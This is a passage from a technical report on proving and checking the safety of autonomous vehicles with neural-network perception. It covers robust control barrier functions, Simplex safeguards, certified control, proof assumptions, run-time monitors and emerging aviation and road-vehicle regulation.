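Another way to make a controller more cautious is to add the perception error to a barrier condition. A *control barrier function* is a safety margin m(x), positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, that a controller uses to choose its actions. Suppose the margin changes at the rate p(x) + q(x)·u when the vehicle takes action u. The action is acceptable if

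p(x) + q(x)·u ≥ −α(m(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it may not shrink at all at the edge.

The controller only has an estimate x̂ of the state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, therefore require

p(x̂) + q(x̂)·u − ε(L_p + L_α + L_q‖u‖) ≥ −α(m(x̂)).

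Here ε is the largest possible distance between x̂ and the true state. The constants L_p, L_q and L_α bound how fast p(x), q(x) and α(m(x)) change with the state. The subtracted term bounds how much the ordinary condition can differ between the estimate and the true state, so an action that satisfies the stricter inequality also satisfies the ordinary condition in the true state. The term grows with the size of the action because misjudging the effect of a larger action causes a larger error in the condition.

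For example, suppose a car directly controls its sideways speed u, positive to the left, and must keep its distance x left of centre below 2.0 m. The margin is 2 − x. If α(m) = m per second, the ordinary condition is u ≤ 2 − x̂, and the robust one is u ≤ 2 − x̂ − ε. With an estimate x̂ of 1.8 m and an error of up to ε = 0.5 m, the ordinary condition lets the car move left at up to 0.2 m/s, while the robust condition requires it to move right at 0.3 m/s or more.

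At every moment, a filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the acceptable action closest to the one the normal controller proposes. Dean and colleagues tested this on a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt within limits. A model trained on 800 images estimated the Segway's position and tilt from camera images. Starting from the same state, the Segway left the safe set with the ordinary filter but stayed inside it with the robust one. The robust filter assumed an error of at most 0.2, and the largest error in its run was 0.201, so strictly speaking the guarantee did not cover that run.

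Two practical shortcuts also weaken the guarantee. The team estimated the constants by sampling states on a grid, which can miss the steepest changes. They describe a common relaxation that penalizes violations of the inequality instead of forbidding them, so the filter always returns an action but may not keep the system safe.

The same inequality can guide retraining, because it gives the largest tolerable error ε_max at each state. Dean and colleagues assume that the error at a state is at most Lγ + σ/√n, where n is the number of training images taken within a distance γ. The first term accounts for differences between nearby states and the second for noise in the training labels. The state therefore needs

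n > (σ / (ε_max − Lγ))²

images nearby. If Lγ is 10 cm and σ is 100 cm, a tolerance of 30 cm requires more than 25 images, and a tolerance of 20 cm more than 100. The error formula suits certain regression methods, however, and nobody can usually guarantee such a bound for a neural network.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The *Simplex architecture* combines a high-performance unverified controller, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The high-performance controller runs for as long as the simple one could still take over and keep the vehicle safe. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture's original purpose was to test new controllers safely on critical systems. The Boeing 777 uses a similar idea, with a secondary controller that follows the control laws of the older 747.

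The monitor must switch to the simple controller before the vehicle leaves the *recovery region*, the set of states from which that controller can keep the vehicle safe. In the braking benchmark, a car at 30 m/s needs about 57 metres to stop and travels 1.5 metres per step, so the monitor has to start braking at about 58 metres. If perception may overstate the distance by 5 metres, the threshold rises to about 63 metres.

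A small recovery region leads to frequent switching. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this by using several verified controllers and having the vehicle compute their recovery regions during operation. They note that safety filters, the main alternative to Simplex, can make commands change rapidly back and forth, which is called chattering.

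The original Simplex architecture does not protect against perception errors, because both controllers rely on the same perception. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) adds a second obstacle detector that uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. This detector uses a geometric algorithm instead of a neural network, so its limits can be calculated. It always detects an obstacle at distance d if the obstacle's height is at least a·d + b, where a and b depend on the sensor and settings. If it detects an obstacle in the car's path that the main network missed, the car brakes.

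The detection distance D, less a small safety margin, determines a speed limit v through

v²/(2A) + vT = D,

where A is the braking deceleration and T is the computing delay. For obstacles at least 0.75 metres high, the limit in their simulation was 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. This corresponds to a guaranteed detection distance of only about 21 metres, although the simulated LiDAR had a range of 100.

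When the car was below the speed limit and the team hid an obstacle from the main software, the results were the same as when the car braked from the first moment. The team also ran the detector on 7,565 labelled obstacles in clear-weather recordings from real roads. An automatic comparison flagged 163 possible misses. After inspecting them, the team attributed them to inaccurate labels or to the detector splitting one vehicle into several parts. The guarantee covers only obstacles that stand still or move away, so it would not have covered the pedestrian in Tempe.

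The LiDAR detector treats a parked car in the next lane as a possible obstacle. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that lets the safeguard use the main network's lane estimate to judge which obstacles matter. They tested it with an obstacle that the main software missed, running ten simulations for each system in each scenario.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
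|---|---|---|
| Main software alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With the original safeguard | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With lane estimates added | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Completed routes took about 15 seconds with either safeguard and 10.5 without one. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both safeguards stopped the car and ended the run. In a separate test, the safeguard reported the obstacle to the route planner before braking, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

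Bansal and colleagues prove that a safeguard loses its guarantee if it relies on a component that also feeds the detector it guards, because a single fault could then disable both. They let the safeguard use lane estimates because the obstacle detector doesn't use them. But in their test, a single network produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same camera and LiDAR data, so glare or a training gap could affect both. Their proof doesn't cover that case because it assumes the lane estimate is correct.

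### Making perception supply evidence

A safeguard with its own perception has to be simple enough to verify, yet good enough to avoid constant false alarms. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue in *Certified Control* that these aims conflict. A simple LiDAR monitor may brake for snowflakes, and adding a snow filter makes it harder to verify. In their design, the main software must submit each proposed action with a *certificate* containing sensor readings that show the action is safe. A small program can then check the certificate, because checking evidence is often much easier than finding it.

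To continue straight ahead, the main software filters out the snow and submits the remaining LiDAR points as a certificate. The checker tests whether every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance, the points span the whole lane, and the gaps between them are small enough. Any nearer obstacle that is wider and taller than the gaps would block at least one laser beam. If the software wrongly discards an obstacle as snow, it leaves a hole in the points and the checker rejects the certificate.

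The checker has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that prepares the certificate. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the checker meets its specification. In tests on a small model car, it accepted certificates despite falling confetti and rejected them when the software had filtered out thin plastic cables that represented fallen branches.

The specification itself has a gap. The certificate lists the LiDAR points and the heights of their rows separately, and the printed checker never tests whether the two lists have the same length. A certificate with suitable heights and no points would pass. The gap was easy to find only because the program is so short, and one more line of code would fix it.

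A camera certificate for lane detection contains the image and the proposed lane lines. The checker tests whether the lines are parallel, are the right distance apart, and match bright or sharp edges in the image. It caught several errors by the driving software openpilot on recordings from real roads, but it also rejected correct lines when the paint had faded or other cars hid the markings.

### Shared blind spots and missing fallbacks

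Jackson and colleagues also built a false lane line that no camera check could detect. They raised one strip of tape on a platform so that, from the car's viewpoint, it looked like a normal line on the floor. A certificate that combined the image with LiDAR points showed that the strip was above the floor. A safeguard that uses only the same camera has the same blind spots, even if engineers carefully verify its code.

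Run-time correction also has this problem, for example when the network misses a car in fog and its percept is the same as it may be on an empty road. To protect against the hidden car, the inverse contract must include it, but then the controller brakes on every empty road. A different sensor can tell the two cases apart, although fog also shortens the range of LiDAR.

Every safeguard also needs a safe action in every state where it may have to intervene, and that action must lead to another state that has one. In other words, the recovery region must be an inductive invariant under the fallback controller. Stopping is not always safe, because a car that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind and a Segway has to keep balancing. Handing control to a human operator is not always safe either, because the operator may not be watching the road, as in the Tempe crash.

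Any repair changes which executions are possible, so engineers have to check the whole loop again. A repair that lets the system switch between controllers may also add a state variable for which controller is active. Engineers can start by replaying the violations that prompted the repair, because if any of them still occurs, they know the repair has failed without attempting a new proof.

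## Judging whether a proof applies to the real vehicle

Even when a repaired system passes every check, the proof is about a model, so a reviewer has to decide whether the vehicle matches that model in every respect the proof relies on. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) describes assumptions as the bridge between the model and the vehicle. If the model has the proved property, and all the assumptions hold for the vehicle and its surroundings, then the vehicle has the property too. If an assumption fails, the vehicle may still be safe, but the proof is no longer a reason to think so.

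### What published guarantees assume

Li and colleagues collected 104 papers, published from 2014 to 2024, on systems that combine software with physical machinery. Of these, 43 were about verification, 36 about control and 25 about safeguards during operation. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by looking for phrases such as "provided that" as well as the word "assume". They left out statements that no observation could contradict, such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably".

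The labels for the assumptions came from the papers themselves and were merged and split until their definitions no longer overlapped. This gave 14 labels in four categories, and two people labelled a sample of 10–20% to check consistency. An assumption could have several labels, and 637 were assigned in total.

| Category | Examples | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Mathematical simplifications, fit between model and machine, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
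| External constraints | Weather, other road users, faults, reliance on a simulator | 19.0% |
| Physical | Laws of motion, actuator limits, starting states, timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | Sensor noise, delay, reliability of learned perception | 8.5% |

The last row amounts to about 54 labels, so at most 13% of the assumptions concerned sensing or perception. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, yet perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind feasibility or performance guarantees. Li and colleagues suspect that many analyses assume accurate sensing without saying so.

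Li and colleagues acknowledge that their counts have limits. They may have counted some perception assumptions under their broad label for mathematical simplifications, and their search favoured papers with explicit guarantees over reports from deployed systems. A reviewer can still conclude from the counts that a missing perception assumption is more likely to be unstated than unnecessary. Li and colleagues recommend that every guarantee come with a short test of how the result changes as sensing gets better or worse.

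### Six assumptions and their evidence

Most closed-loop proofs depend on the following six assumptions.

| Assumption | Evidence for it | How its failure would show in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Logged runs on the relevant surfaces and at the relevant speeds | The vehicle moves further in a step than the model allows |
| Timing | The longest delay from taking an image to moving the wheels | Weaving, late commands or missing images |
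| Sensor model | Real images with independently measured states | Percepts disagree with another sensor |
| Environment range | Measurements of conditions along the routes | Failures cluster in a condition nobody listed |
| Sampling of data | A record of how engineers chose the data, compared with actual use | Large errors occur more often than predicted |
| Tool and arithmetic | An independent check of the result | The vehicle leaves the computed sets although the other assumptions hold |

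Engineers can check the dynamics one step at a time. For the one-equation car, they log the percept z(t) and measure the position before and after the step with a more accurate system. The movement that the controller doesn't explain is

w(t) = x(t+1) − x(t) + 0.2 z(t),

and the proof assumes that it never exceeds 10 cm. If each position measurement may be off by 2 cm, the calculated w(t) may be off by 4 cm. A result of up to 6 cm therefore confirms the assumption for that step, a result above 14 cm refutes it, and anything in between leaves it open.

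Limits that the vehicle rarely reaches are harder to confirm. The braking benchmark assumes that full braking slows the car at 7.93 m/s². If a wet road allows only 5 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s grows from 25 to 40 metres. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² looks the same in the log on both surfaces, so months of ordinary driving data could match the model without providing evidence about an emergency stop.

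The average delay can be misleading. Suppose the one-equation car starts at the centre, with the same worst errors and pushes as before. It can get up to 1.0 m from the centre if its percepts are current and 1.5 m if they are three steps old. If they are four steps old, it can get 2.3 m away, which is outside the safe set. The car also begins to weave, because it keeps correcting for a position it has already left.

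Assumptions about missing images are easier to check. Li and colleagues cite a proof that assumes at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. Software can check this by counting the missing measurements.

To check the sensor model, engineers need images from the real camera, taken at positions that another instrument has measured. For a perception contract, they use these images to measure conformance. For a surrogate, they also have to compare the network's responses to real images with its responses to generated ones.

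A sensor fault may not show up in the vehicle's own log. If a mechanic mounts the camera 10 cm to one side of where the software expects it, the lane-keeping car drives 10 cm off centre and records its distance from the centre as zero.

Evidence about the environment is always incomplete. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), the consensus of a working group of the engineering society IEEE, points out that nobody can model an aspect of the environment that nobody knows about. Engineers can measure rain and light along a route and compare them with the declared limits, but those measurements would not have revealed the trouble with cones and a broken-down car of the same colour. A reviewer can at least ask whether somebody examines each near miss for conditions missing from the list.

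Data can cover every permitted condition and still misrepresent how often each one occurs. Mitra and colleagues stress that error frequencies are only useful if the dataset reflects operating conditions. Suppose the claimed share of runs with an error beyond the stated bound is 5%. If that is right, the probability of four or more such runs in an independent sample of 20 is only 1.6%, so seeing four is a good reason to suspect the dataset's sampling. Counting these runs requires a second measurement of the true state.

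The remaining assumption is that the verification tool works. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a 2026 conference paper by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), suggests that an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, its qualification should match the risk.

A program other than the verifier can check a barrier function by confirming its three conditions, without knowing how it was found. A reachability result over 238 steps is harder to check, because a second tool usually has to repeat the calculation. A carefully built tool rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that rounding errors can only make the computed sets larger.

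### Comparing predictions with hardware

A run on a physical vehicle tests all these assumptions together. Fremont and colleagues ran track tests with a hesitating pedestrian, and the outcome matched the simulated outcome in 19 of 23 runs.

That is encouraging, but a "safe" verdict matters most, and only 15 of the runs tested one. One of the 15 was unsafe, so the failure rate in those cases could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence, even if the runs were independent. They were not fully independent, because the team repeated only five cases. The tests also compared the track runs with individual simulations, not with a proof.

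More recent work on verification gives little evidence of this kind. Geng and colleagues, Peper and colleagues, and Miao and colleagues tested their methods on simulated systems, and Akinwande and colleagues used simulated images. Such tests can establish that one method gives tighter bounds than another, but not how much of the guarantee would still hold with a real camera, a worn tyre or a delayed command.

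Testing a proof directly would take many runs. After 25 safe runs, the failure rate could still be 11%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 safe runs, or about 12 half-days on the track at the pedestrian team's pace.

Engineers can learn much more from each run if they check the intermediate quantities as well as the outcome. At ten steps a second, 25 runs of 30 seconds contain 7,500 steps. At each step, engineers can check whether the percept was in the permitted set, whether the vehicle moved as the model allows and whether the command arrived in time. Successive steps resemble each other, so they are not independent tests. But one clear violation refutes an assumption, even if the vehicle stayed safe.

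### Monitoring assumptions on the road

A *monitor* is software that checks a condition while the vehicle operates. It can't check the perception contract directly, because that would require the true state, which the vehicle doesn't know. In an alternative described by Mitra and colleagues, a program first analyses the controller and the vehicle without the network, allowing perception to return anything. It then derives a condition describing which sequences of network outputs would keep the system safe. Engineers restrict this condition to quantities the vehicle can observe, which gives them a monitor that needs only the network's outputs.

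The one-equation car shows what a monitor of this general kind can detect. Its equation implies

z(t+1) − 0.8 z(t) = w(t) + v(t+1) − v(t).

If errors are at most 0.5 m and pushes are at most 0.1 m, the right-hand side stays between −1.1 m and 1.1 m, so a value outside this range means that an assumption has failed. If the network suddenly misplaces the car by 3 m, the monitor raises an alarm at once.

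If the same 3 m error is present when the system switches on, the two error terms cancel and the monitor raises no alarm. The car then drives 3 m off centre while its percepts approach zero. An error that grows slowly to 3 m has the same effect. Checking for consistency over time therefore detects sudden faults well but is poor at detecting lasting bias.

A second positioning system can catch the bias. If it is accurate to within 30 cm, the two estimates should never differ by more than 80 cm, so the monitor raises an alarm if they do. It will catch every camera error above 1.1 m, and the car can tolerate errors of up to 1.5 m. Even a second system accurate only to 50 cm would catch every error the car can't tolerate. The proof then relies on the second system's accuracy instead of the network's. That accuracy may be much easier to support, but the proof also needs a safe response to the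 alarm.

Monitors can't determine how a vehicle should respond to the changes they detect. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car whose brakes have weakened. A monitor can detect this, but somebody still has to decide whether the car should brake earlier, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether, and then verify that choice.

Other monitors detect images unlike those in the training data, a task called *out-of-distribution detection*. Such a monitor may miss an ordinary-looking image that the network gets wrong, and it may reject an unusual image that the network gets right. At twenty images a second, even a rate of one false alarm per 100,000 images means a false alarm about every 83 minutes.

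Leahy and colleagues point out that neither run-time monitoring nor out-of-distribution detection is designed to show that the model no longer describes the vehicle or its environment. For example, a car with worn tyres may violate the proof's assumptions even in perfect weather, and unlike with fog, waiting for conditions to improve won't fix the problem. The Bayesian check by Peper and colleagues addresses part of this problem for a new environment, but it needs data with known true states.

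### What regulators and standards ask for

In aviation, most of the relevant rules are still being drafted. Issue 2 of EASA's guidance on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or act under their oversight. Proposed Issue 03, released on 3 June 2026, adds systems that may operate with little or no human intervention. Comments were due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). Separately, in November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act.

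In its conference paper, EASA asks for evidence, but not a formal proof, that a system performs its intended function safely within a declared operational domain. The evidence includes requirements, robustness tests, data controls, monitoring after deployment and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment.

EASA has nevertheless explored where formal methods could help. Its project with the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, concluded that these methods can assess a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some objectives in the guidance. It demonstrated them on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for ground maintenance. Because that network doesn't control a vehicle, the project supports using formal evidence about a component but doesn't address closed-loop safety.

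The industry standard for aircraft systems with machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. Slides from August 2025 by the joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which appeared that June, still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives June 2027 as the target for a companion document with supporting information. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's library, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such technology with confidence.

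A UN forum approved the first global rules on fully automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They also need an audited safety management system, credible test environments and continuous monitoring after deployment. The evidence includes simulation, track tests and trials on real roads.

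The central document is a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, also lists a valid safety case and the manufacturer's test environment among the draft's requirements in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

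The two legal instruments are a global technical regulation and a UN regulation for vehicle approval. Countries that have joined a 1998 agreement, including the United States, decide how to bring the global technical regulation into their own law. The UN regulation is still pending. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. The forum's working party is also preparing guidance on what counts as evidence, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

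Three standards help developers build such a case. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a network misreading an unusual scene. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, including the data used to develop them. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address and leaves the choice of methods largely to the developer. None of the three requires a closed-loop proof.

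A closed-loop proof can thus serve as evidence under these frameworks, but the assessor decides whether to accept it. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, note that some standards allow, recommend or require formal methods. Under DO-333, for example, formal analysis can replace some tests of conventional aircraft software. But that precedent doesn't settle how an assessor should treat a proof that depends on a sample of camera images.

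### The dispute over practical value

Critics can point out that the models are far from a real car in traffic. Azaiez and colleagues reviewed 181 papers that applied formal methods to autonomous robots between 2007 and 2024. The system model was a set of states with transitions between them in 117 papers, and a set of differential equations, the usual way to describe continuous motion, in only 12. Only 31 papers covered a component based on machine learning or similar techniques.

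The gap is wide even for methods designed for cameras. Mitra and colleagues write that most realistic, state-of-the-art networks are too large to verify formally. Traffic also enlarges the model of the vehicle's surroundings. Ten other road users, each with two coordinates, a heading and a speed, add 40 state variables, while the quadrotor in the tool competition has 12 in total. The model also needs assumptions about what those road users may do. No car is safe if they can do anything, so the model has to restrict them, and the proof then doesn't cover drivers who break those restrictions, including some who cause accidents.

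Defenders reply that testing can also be infeasible. Leahy and colleagues consider a requirement of less than one accident per million hours. Confirming it with real-world data would mean operating unverified systems for a long time. By the 3/n rule, 95% confidence requires about three million hours without an accident. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years, and a software update could make much of that evidence obsolete.

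Small models can also expose mistakes unrelated to the camera. In Tempe, Uber's car suppressed braking for one second, which added 20 metres to the 42 metres it needed to stop. A model with perfect perception and a simple stopping-distance calculation would have shown that the car could not stop for anything it recognised as an emergency less than about 62 metres away. The engineers would then have had to justify relying on the operator or remove the delay.

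A proof also narrows the search for a cause after a failure, in a way that even a million safe test runs would not. Suppose the one-equation car leaves its band. If the proof is correct, no sequence of errors below 1.5 m could have caused this while the other assumptions held. Investigators can look for a larger error, a stronger push, an old percept or a fault in the proof.

The defenders argue convincingly for including proofs in a safety case, but the critics are right that a proof can't yet be the whole safety case for a car in mixed traffic. A taxiing aircraft or a farm robot is a better candidate because it meets few other vehicles and its operator can restrict where and when it runs. For a car, engineers can choose a narrower claim, such as that it stops for a stationary obstacle of a given height on a dry road. They can test the assumptions behind that claim on a track in a few days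 and use other evidence for hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.
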